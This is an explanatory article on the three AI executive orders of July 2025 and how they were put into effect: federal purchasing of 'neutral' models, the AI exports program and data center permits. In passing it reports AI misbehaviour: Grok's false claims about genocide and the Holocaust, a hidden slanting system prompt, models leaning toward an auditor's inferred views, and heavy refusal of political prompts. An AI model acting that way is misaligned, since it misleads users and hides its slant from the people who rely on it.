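# Trump's three AI executive orders of July 23, 2025: neutral models, AI exports and data center permits

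## The July 2025 event and what the orders could do

On July 23, 2025, US President Donald Trump signed three executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI) at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race". Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits federal agencies to buying large language models (LLMs) that are truthful and ideologically neutral. LLMs are generative AI models, trained on vast data, that answer prompts in natural language. Executive Order 14320 sets up federal support for companies that export complete packages of American AI. Executive Order 14318 is meant to speed federal permits for large data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. The White House published America's AI Action Plan, its general AI policy document, the same day.

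### The summit

The All-In podcast, a talk show run by four technology investors, hosted the summit with the Hill and Valley Forum, which Fortune (2025) described as a coalition of American legislators and tech investors. One of the four podcasters, David Sacks, was also the White House's AI and crypto "czar". He was helping to host the ceremony for a policy he had helped write, and Trump thanked him from the stage for organizing it. The summit took place at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, before an audience Fortune called "Silicon Valley's elite". According to NYSE's *Winning the AI Race*, a set of video interviews the stock exchange recorded there, Trump's speech was his first major one on AI of his second term.

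Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, a transcript of the speech and the signing, shows Trump greeting Jensen Huang and Lisa Su of the rival chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir. He also greeted several of the officials whose departments would have to carry out the orders: Howard Lutnick (Commerce), Doug Burgum (Interior), Chris Wright (Energy) and Lee Zeldin (Environmental Protection Agency). Trump said Zeldin was probably the most important man present because he "produces fast permits".

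### The AI Action Plan

Trump had requested the plan that January in Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to produce it (Federal Register, 2025). Three of them signed the plan's introduction: Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio in his role as national security adviser. They presented its contents as recommendations the administration could deliver in the near term. The plan has no legal force of its own.

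According to *The Trump Administration's 2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, the plan contains 90 policy positions under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Protecting workers, keeping AI trustworthy and free of ideological bias, and guarding it against misuse or theft are priorities across all three. Each order carries out part of the plan. The purchasing order falls under innovation and the priority on bias, the permitting order under infrastructure, and the export order under diplomacy. In his speech, Trump named infrastructure as the first pillar, exports as the second, and "getting rid of woke" as the third, although the last is a small part of the plan's innovation chapter.

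The think tank AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the administration's 28-page plan as an executive-led strategy with minimal reliance on Congress. This approach allowed Trump to sign three orders on the day the plan was published, but it also limited the orders to what a president can do alone.

### The speech

Trump's speech lasted 54 minutes and ran to about 9,000 words, according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). Much of it concerned tariffs, coal and women's sports. Paulo Carvão, a commentator at Harvard, wrote in *AI Action Plan Channels Rally Energy, Ignites US Policy Debate* (2025) that the speech combined campaign-style showmanship with concrete proposals.

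Trump compared the AI industry to a newborn baby and said politics and "foolish rules" must not stop it. He still allowed for some rules but wanted them to be "more brilliant than even the technology itself", and he gave no example of one.

He was much more definite about state laws. If fifty states regulate AI, he argued, a company that sells nationwide has to follow the strictest of them, so one hostile governor could put it out of business. He wanted a single federal standard that overrides state laws, and he wanted to keep foreign governments from setting the terms in the same way. None of the three orders overrides state law. An executive order cannot by itself displace a state statute, and the Senate had recently voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. Trump issued another order on the subject that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*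 (2025).

Trump also took a firm position on copyright in the speech, but the orders did not address it. He said developers could not be expected to pay for every book and article a model learns from, just as a person who reads a book does not owe the author a fee for the knowledge. Copying or plagiarizing an article would still not be allowed. He also argued that Chinese developers do not pay, and that Americans had to be able to operate under the same rules.

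Trump spoke of China mostly as the competitor to beat, though he also professed great respect for President Xi. He said that the United States led "very substantially" in AI but trailed in electricity, because China had added eleven times as much generating capacity in the last year of the Biden administration. He promised that the United States would add at least as much as China from then on. He argued for the export order by saying that Biden's limits on AI exports had driven friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers.

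The passage on "woke" AI was the most heated. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, and that the government would now deal only with AI that pursued truth, fairness and strict impartiality. He claimed that Biden had made diversity, equity and inclusion a guiding principle of American AI development. That is a lopsided account of Biden's October 2023 order, which listed advancing equity and civil rights as one of eight principles and put safety and security first.

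### From "artificial" to "super"

Trump proposed renaming "artificial intelligence". "We should change the name. I actually mean that," he said, arguing that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius".

He did mean it. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" undersold the technology and that the US government would call it "super intelligence", according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). He then put the name to a vote on his social network, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434. The copy he posted also bore the signatures of six technology leaders, including Huang, Elon Musk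 and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

The order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" changes less than its title might suggest. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, so it includes even simple prediction programs. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and presidential orders keep their wording, so the three orders of July 2025 still use "AI", while newer documents about them may use "SI". Kratsios had 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress to enact.

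Compliance has been patchy. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms appeared on the same State Department page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", which he could do because a president's order does not bind a state government.

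### What an executive order can and cannot do

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines the term as a written directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. The president has to cite the legal authority for it, which can come only from the Constitution or a statute. An order binds the officials who receive it. It does not amend a law or appropriate money, and it imposes no duty on private companies unless a statute already allows the government to do so.

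The three orders of July 2025 close with nearly identical provisions to this effect. These provisions settle many questions, although lawyers treat them as boilerplate.

- Agencies keep the powers that Congress gave them, and the orders do not alter those powers. If a statute requires an environmental review, the agency still has to carry it out.
- Agencies must act consistently with applicable law and within available appropriations. An official who wants to lend to a foreign buyer of American AI needs a lending program that Congress has already authorized and funded.
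- The orders create no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. A data center developer whose permit comes late cannot sue on the strength of Executive Order 14318, and a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot is biased cannot sue on the strength of Executive Order 14319.

The last provision leaves agencies open to legal challenge, but only under other laws. A company that loses a contract can still protest under procurement law, and neighbors of a data center can go to court over a deficient environmental review. A judge will not accept the president's order as an excuse for violating those laws.

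Orders are also easy to undo. Trump reminded his audience that he had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and a successor could do the same to his. Contracts that agencies sign and permits they grant in the meantime are harder to reverse, so how quickly agencies act matters more than it would for a statute.

### Three kinds of leverage

Since Trump could not legislate, each order had to work through something the government already controls.

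The order on neutral models works through the government's own purchasing. Like any large customer, an agency can write conditions into a contract without a new statute, and a vendor that wants the sale has to meet them. The order doesn't affect developers that sell nothing to the government. Trump only encouraged the rest of the market, inviting all American companies to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in their technology. Whether the order affects the models that ordinary people use therefore depends on whether vendors keep one version for every customer or build a separate one for agencies.

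To promote exports, diplomats can argue for an American bid, and federal credit agencies can offer financing that makes it cheaper. Export promotion is probably the weakest of the three tools, since it depends on companies choosing to assemble the packages and foreign buyers wanting them.

The federal government issues some of the permits data centers need and owns land where they could be built, so the president can directly order faster federal reviews and offer federal sites. But zoning boards, state utility commissions and most grid operators do not answer to him. Trump told the executives that every company would have the right to build its own power plant and sell the surplus to the grid. He could not grant that right by signing an order, because states decide where most power plants may go.

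### Reactions to the package

The technology industry was broadly pleased, as the guest list suggests. *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, names Meta among those that welcomed the change of course. The nonprofit, which brings together companies and civil-society groups, saw a significant shift from the previous administration's approach but some continuity in support for testing AI models and for basic science.

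Eight of the largest technology companies had also spent a combined $36 million on lobbying so far in 2025. Meta's share was $13.8 million, and Nvidia's spending was up 388% on the year before. These figures come from Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, and were cited in a Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced.

On July 22, the day before the summit and before the text was released, more than 90 organizations opposed to the White House plan launched a "People's AI Action Plan". Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Big Tech interests had written the White House plan to advance AI "that's used on us, not by us". The signatories that Common Dreams lists include the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Friends of the Earth, Color of Change and National Nurses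 United. MLex's *Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan* (2025) adds the Writers Guild of America East, whose members have a stake in what Trump said about copyright. By March 2026, the number of signatories given in Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025) had passed 130.

In the copy of the coalition's statement published by the consumer group Public Citizen, the signatories mainly argue that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities that AI affects most should decide where it is used, and whether some systems are used at all. They also argue that institutions overwhelmingly use AI in coercive settings such as policing and immigration, and they reject the idea that a country must choose between safety and innovation. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the counter-plan's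 aims as public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all.

The statement came out before the orders, so it responded to the agenda its signatories expected and could not address the orders' wording. Their charge that industry wrote the plan also goes further than the public evidence supports. The lobbying figures and Sacks's two roles show that industry had unusual access, but not that it wrote the plan.

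In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), EPIC objected to the plan's recommendation that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary AI funding, and limit that funding where the rules might make it less effective. EPIC saw this as a piece of the moratorium that the Senate had just voted down.

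## The order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing

Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agency heads to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump writes in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but that it has a duty, as a customer, to reject models that sacrifice accuracy for an ideological agenda.

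### What the order requires

Trump singles out the ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), calling it "an existential threat to reliable AI". His broad definition covers models that suppress or distort facts about race or sex, discriminate on either ground, manipulate which races and sexes appear in their outputs, or incorporate concepts like unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Few people would defend a model that distorts facts. But on a literal reading, the definition also covers a model that accurately explains systemic racism, a contested idea with a large academic literature.

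Trump gives three examples of biased models without naming them. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three examples are about images, yet the binding part of the order covers only LLMs. For image generators and other models, agencies decide whether to apply the principles, using factors set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

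The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

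Agencies have to write the principles into each new LLM contract. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of taking the model out of service.

### One slanted instruction in three places

How much the order forbids depends on its exception for judgments that users ask for or can see. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot whose developer has instructed it to answer questions about the minimum wage by putting the case for raising it first and making that case sound stronger.

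If the instruction is in a hidden system prompt (the standing instructions a developer or deployer gives a model), it breaks the order, because the developer has deliberately encoded a partisan judgment and an employee who asks a plain question about the minimum wage cannot know that the answer is slanted.

If the developer publishes the system prompt and links to it from the chat window, the answers are as slanted as before, but users can readily find the judgment behind them. The ban on encoding that judgment then no longer applies. Trump's directions to OMB let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, which supports this reading. A strict official could still object that the chatbot is not a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, a requirement with no exception for disclosure. But accepting that objection would make the ban's exception for disclosed judgments almost pointless, so the lenient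 reading is probably right.

If a federal employee tells a chatbot to slant its answers, and the system prompt contains no such instruction, nobody has broken the order. The employee asked for the slant, just as a speechwriter might ask for a one-sided speech.

The order is therefore mostly a rule against concealed, intentional slant. If a model leans one way because of its training data and nobody meant it to, the developer has not "intentionally" encoded anything, although the model may still fail the demand for neutrality.

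Such hidden instructions exist. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), a paper on how models reason about identity, mentions a leaked system prompt that told a model from Elon Musk's company xAI to "avoid any answers that are woke". That instruction is as ideological as one to promote DEI, and hiding either would break the order.

### The budget office's memo

OMB had 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the memo known as M-26-04 on December 11, 21 days late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every LLM vendor:

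- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox

Large developers already prepare most of this for their ordinary customers, so meeting the minimum takes little extra work. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It may also ask about training done abroad, changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and any changes a reseller has made to the model. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) where possible.

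The system prompt is therefore optional, even though the minimum-wage case depends on it. An agency that obtains only the four required items could buy the chatbot without ever learning about the hidden instruction.

Vought also told agencies to label the requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label may increase vendors' legal risk under the False Claims Act, which penalizes contractors who get federal money through material false statements.

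Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB extends it.

Vought's memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Those words remain in the order, which a memo cannot amend. But a contracting officer who works from the memo will not see DEI singled out, which makes the rule easier to apply even-handedly but less predictable.

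### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs government-wide purchasing contracts, so its standard terms reach many vendors at once. In March 2026 it circulated a draft clause, 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their AI systems followed the principles. The draft named DEI but omitted the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can see, so publishing the minimum-wage instruction would not have made its developer compliant.

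The draft also gave the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred those systems from refusing tasks because of a vendor's policies. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on military use of its models.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. Most of it was softer, but Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, identify the neutrality terms as the one part that became stricter. The draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance and no longer mentioned commercial efforts. GSA also dropped the reference to DEI and listed the ways a contractor might introduce bias, including training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.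 The list mattered most to integrators, which build products on other companies' models, because they often write the system prompts. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, advised integrators to document their choices.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft kept the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues wrote that GSA had removed it, while Letson and colleagues listed it among the provisions that had stayed largely the same. The difference matters a lot to developers whose models decline dangerous requests.

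GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August 3 deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal vendors, made a similar point in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that a model's neutrality depends largely on its training data and weights, so an integrator could configure everything correctly and still be held responsible for the base model's behavior.

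GSA then conceded most of these points. At the end of September it issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors now owe only "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. GSA also removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, but a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley) reports that GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of commercial contracts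 on November 6 and follow with formal rulemaking.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when Will (2026) asked her about the missing principles for *‘Hallelujah’*. She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

The order still directs agencies to require compliance with both principles in every LLM contract, but the final GSA clause covers little beyond truth-seeking. An agency that relies on the clause alone arguably falls short of the order and needs terms of its own. The Pentagon now has its own templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the principles into contracts. Its pricing and contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent them to buyers on October 20, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for new policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*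 (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase.

### The case for the order

The argument for the order has four steps: models carry ideological judgments, a buyer may refuse such models, officials can measure neutrality, and disclosure gives them enough information to do so.

Models almost certainly carry ideological judgments. People choose the training data and write the system prompts, and Trump's examples and the leaked "woke" instruction show the results leaning in opposite directions. Critics can fairly object that every concept in the order's account of DEI comes from the left. The order's defenders can answer that the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" covers either side, but that answer works only if officials enforce the ban against both.

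The First Amendment partly determines whether the government may refuse to buy these models. The Supreme Court has let the government choose which speech to pay for in its own programs, notably in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it ruled that the government could not use a funding condition to control what recipients say outside the program it funds. By that logic, an agency can specify how its own chatbot should answer, but it would have a much weaker case for rejecting a vendor over what the vendor's public chatbot tells everyone else. The order makes this distinction hard to maintain because it directs agencies to look at how developers built a model, and a developer may sell the same base model to everyone.

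*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* argues that, because people will always dispute what counts as bias or truth, the order turns federal contracting into a tool for disciplining developers whose models engage with social identity in progressive ways. It also reports, as an anecdote, that GPT-5 differed from earlier models in how openly it discussed politics, and Claude 4 in how much compassion it expressed. This is weak evidence about the order, because Claude 4 came out two months before Trump signed it and GPT-5 about two weeks after.

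Civil-liberties groups have similar worries about the final GSA clause. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she wants the government to test models for bias, but that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people and could let officials reject a vendor for content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room to push a political agenda, but that an administration could still interpret it broadly enough to do so. The best reply is that a vendor can give agencies a separately configured version and leave its public product alone, which protects its other speech as long as officials judge only the version they are buying.

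The weakest step is measuring whether a model complies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that terms like "neutral, nonpartisan" lack objective, testable criteria, so contracting officers would enforce them inconsistently. The June draft made this worse by letting the government use benchmarks it did not have to share in advance.

Vought's memo suggests one workable method, which is to test models with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester asks a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compares the two answers for length, quality, caveats and refusals. This can reveal unequal treatment without defining the political center. But a model that gave equal weight to both sides on whether human activity is warming the climate would pass this test even though it violated the order's requirement of scientific accuracy.

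The choice of test can also change the result. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites a 2026 paper whose title describes models as "progressive in principle, centrist in practice" and their bias as "instrument-dependent". *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) cites another paper whose title includes the claim that bias audits "capture sycophancy to the inferred auditor", meaning that a model may lean toward whatever views it infers its examiner holds.

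Refusals are another problem. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) describes a test of six models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic that combined four measures into one bias score. DeepSeek-R1 responded to 99.3% of the prompts, but DeepSeek Chat responded to only 12.7%. The researchers excluded flat refusals from every measure except the one for staying on topic. This is sensible, but it means most of DeepSeek Chat's score is based on about an eighth of the prompts. The order does not specify whether a model that avoids politics is neutral or merely unhelpful, so a federal buyer would have to decide.

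Testing can still be useful. Some narrower questions are easier to settle, such as whether a model tells everyone the same facts, which *ConsistencyAI* (2025) checks across demographic groups. Developers also test their own models. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, cites OpenAI's own evaluation of political bias, as well as a position paper whose title fairly summarizes the problem, "Political neutrality in AI is impossible but here is how to approximate it". An approximate measure of neutrality can justify questioning a vendor or examining a model more closely, but it is a poor basis for ending a contract and billing the vendor.

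The remaining approach is disclosure. Its main advantage is that officials do not have to dictate what a model should answer, which also makes it the approach least likely to violate the First Amendment. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy doubts that it tells agencies enough. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that OMB set no minimum level of detail for their documents. She notes that xAI published no system card when it first released Grok 4. A later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what xAI was doing about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Agencies can ask for test results under the memo and run their own tests under the GSA clause, but they do not have to do either.

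Hickok also complains that reports of bad outputs go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. She is only partly right, because the memo also requires agencies to let their own staff report violations, though it doesn't guarantee this option to members of the public who use an agency's chatbot.

### Existing contracts and the Grok complaint

Hickok's most serious charge is that the government's biggest AI suppliers may escape the rules because they signed their contracts before the memo came out. Under the memo, agencies should amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", which she calls "a massive loophole".

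The loophole for existing contracts has a time limit. Vought told agencies to add the new terms, at the latest, before they use any option to extend a contract. xAI's deal, which offers Grok to agencies for $0.42 each, began in September 2025 and runs for 18 months, so it could continue unamended until about March 2027, a long time to use a model that may already be breaking the principles. OpenAI's $1 deal ran only until August 2026, and any new contract to replace it would have to include the terms. However, Vought's wording is weaker for extensions, where agencies "should" add the terms, than for new contracts, where they "must".

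A coalition of civil-society groups, including Hickok's, told OMB that buying or deploying Grok violated the order. They cited its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent skepticism about how many people died in the Holocaust. These are failures of truth-seeking on almost any reading, so the complaint does not depend on a contested idea of neutrality. It is also a good test of whether the administration will apply the order to a model whose owner shares its dislike of "woke" AI.

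Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". According to Hickok, the administration had not imposed any by late March 2026. It was expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform with more than three million military and civilian users.

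## The order on exporting American AI

In the second order, Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program, which would invite groups of companies to propose AI packages for foreign buyers. His stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries.

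### What goes into a package

Engineers call the layers of technology that an application depends on its "stack". A full-stack export package has to cover five of them:

- hardware, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labeling systems, which collect, clean and tag the data that models use
- AI models and systems
- security measures that protect those models and systems
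- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming or education

*Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example of how American companies might export AI together. A model developer such as OpenAI could team up with a cloud provider such as Microsoft and a chip company such as Nvidia. They would build a data center in one country and sell access to models there for a set of applications.

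A proposal must also name its target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, describe how much of the hardware is made in the United States, and list the federal help the companies want. It must comply with US export controls and the rules on outbound investment and end users.

Trump left open how American a package had to be. The International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce Department's export-promotion arm, settled that in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each group needs an American company as its "anchor member" to lead the bid. US content should make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, though this is a presumption rather than a strict rule. That flexibility helps applicants because much of advanced AI chip manufacturing takes place in Taiwan.

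Models must be at least 51% American-owned, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A French open-weight model could qualify if an American company deployed, secured and supported it, but a Chinese one could not. Companies from "countries of concern" such as China also cannot join as members, subcontractors or local partners.

In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the model or the largest share of the hardware. ITA calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise" and allows this only in packages for the company's own country.

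### What selection brings

The order makes the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a set of agencies chaired by the secretary of state, responsible for federal support. Its members must use their tools "to the maximum extent permitted by law". These include loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which covers investors against losses from events such as expropriation.

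ITA promised less in its call. A selected package gets one or more of four benefits: introductions to foreign officials and advocacy on specific deals, a place at government events, priority in export license reviews, and priority referrals to the agencies that offer financing. Each agency still applies its own lending standards. ITA states that selection doesn't guarantee a license, financing, advocacy or a sale, and that Commerce may support a competitor if it thinks that serves the national interest.

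According to IAPS, the Export-Import Bank could have up to $135 billion in loans outstanding in 2025 and was using only $34.1 billion of that. The International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in developing countries, had $11 billion available under a $60 billion limit. IAPS judged that even all of this money would not add much to the financing American technology companies can already get, although a partial loan might persuade an exporter to structure a deal differently.

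### From the order to 33 packages

Commerce launched the program on October 21, 2025, the last of the 90 days Trump had allowed, as the law firm Baker Botts noted. In a notice that the Federal Register published on October 28, the department asked the public how to run the program. ITA's *AI Exports Program RFI* (2025) set a deadline of November 28, though SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, filed its response on December 13.

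The call for proposals took another few months. In ITA's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), published on March 16, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that continued American leadership depended on exporting AI to allies. Applications opened on April 1 and closed on June 30. ITA's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reported a total of 78 applications.

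Commerce had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that, so even companies that applied on the last day could have expected an answer by late September. It announced its choices about two months later, on November 16. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, in line with Trump's order to call AI "Super Intelligence".

Commerce selected 33 packages. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American commercial diplomats will offer them to foreign governments and other customers from a "menu". Unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals, and ITA set no limit on the number of packages it may select.

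A second phase opened on November 30 for what Commerce calls "on-demand" consortia, which companies form in response to a specific deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* says these need to cover only the layers the deal requires. For example, a country that already has a data center could buy a model and the security for it without paying for new hardware.

This change is sensible but hard to reconcile with the order, which requires every proposal under the public call to include a full-stack package. Commerce could argue that on-demand deals fall outside that call. The conflict may never matter legally, since nobody can enforce the order in court.

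The 33 selections appear to have led to no sale or federal loan by early December 2026, so more than 16 months after Trump signed the order, the program has produced only a list of offers. Three weeks is a short time in which to sell a data center, so the lack of deals is weak evidence about whether the program will work. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that companies on the list have won access to government support, not an export contract.

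### A consortium of one

The 33 packages have 19 anchor companies, because several companies lead more than one. The chipmaker AMD leads 11, a third of the total. OpenAI leads one package and is its only member.

ITA's rules allow a consortium with one member, because they set no minimum size and let a member cover several layers. They also require the largest supplier in each layer, by value, to be a member. As the only member, OpenAI therefore has to be the largest supplier in all five layers, including hardware. It can presumably meet that test without making chips, since cloud services count as part of the hardware layer and ITA promised to interpret the layers "expansively".

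AMD's packages are probably closer to what Trump had in mind, because AMD mainly sells chips and needs partners to supply most of the other layers. But full stacks were originally meant to make buying American technology simpler, and a foreign government would still have to compare 33 packages, 11 of them from AMD. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, explained at a think tank event that foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to find their way around the American technology industry's many products, while Chinese companies sell packages that are easy to understand. IAPS quotes him as saying that America needs "to make it easy".

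The Salesforce package shows that a full stack need not involve a new data center. Stan reports that it runs on Hyperforce, the company's existing cloud architecture, and uses Informatica, a data-management business, for the data layer. AI agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform use the company's own xGen models or models from other developers. The package is largely the company's ordinary product range, arranged to cover the five layers. A foreign ministry might well want it, but the companies could have put it together without an executive order.

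### Would buyers otherwise choose China?

The case for the program depends on three claims: that some countries would adopt Chinese systems without it, that federal help can change which deals happen, and that American companies can sell AI widely without supplying those who would misuse it.

Kratsios's remarks about simple Chinese packages are the main support for the first claim. IAPS adds a plausible economic reason. American companies may neglect poorer countries because there is less money to make there, while the US government cares about those countries for strategic reasons that don't affect company profits.

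ITA tried to direct the program toward such markets. It told applicants to identify their foreign competition and said that a proposal would generally be stronger if American engagement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But it did not require applicants to name a buyer, so the selection of a package is not evidence that anyone was about to buy a Chinese one instead.

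Some countries may not want a large AI system from either side. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has made recommendations for the program, points to a one-gigawatt data center project in Kenya that has reportedly stalled. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had planned it. IFP advised Commerce to look for evidence of lasting demand at the proposed scale and to let companies offer smaller packages. Where demand is low, the realistic alternative to an American data center may be a small one or none. The on-demand phase partly addresses this concern because buyers no longer have to take all five layers.

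### Does federal help change anything?

The second claim is the weakest. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration must treat the program as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They wrote in June, before Commerce had selected anything, and the Salesforce package suggests they were right to worry. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. American diplomats will help with some of its future foreign sales, and it will be very hard to tell which sales depended on that help.

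IAPS had raised a similar doubt in 2025. It saw the order as an attempt to generalize Trump's May 2025 deals to send chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Those deals needed the government because American companies required licenses to ship the chips. Where companies can export freely, IAPS found it hard to say what the program would add. It also doubted that industry would be enthusiastic about such rigid packages. The 78 applications are some evidence of enthusiasm, although an applicant risks little beyond the cost of preparing a proposal.

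The U.S. Department of Commerce's best evidence that advocacy works is the value of the deals officials supported. *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with more than $383 billion in deals since Trump returned to office, against $73.4 billion over the same period under Biden. That total covers commercial advocacy in general, not just AI. Some of the winning companies would also have won without official support, so the total doesn't measure how much difference advocacy made.

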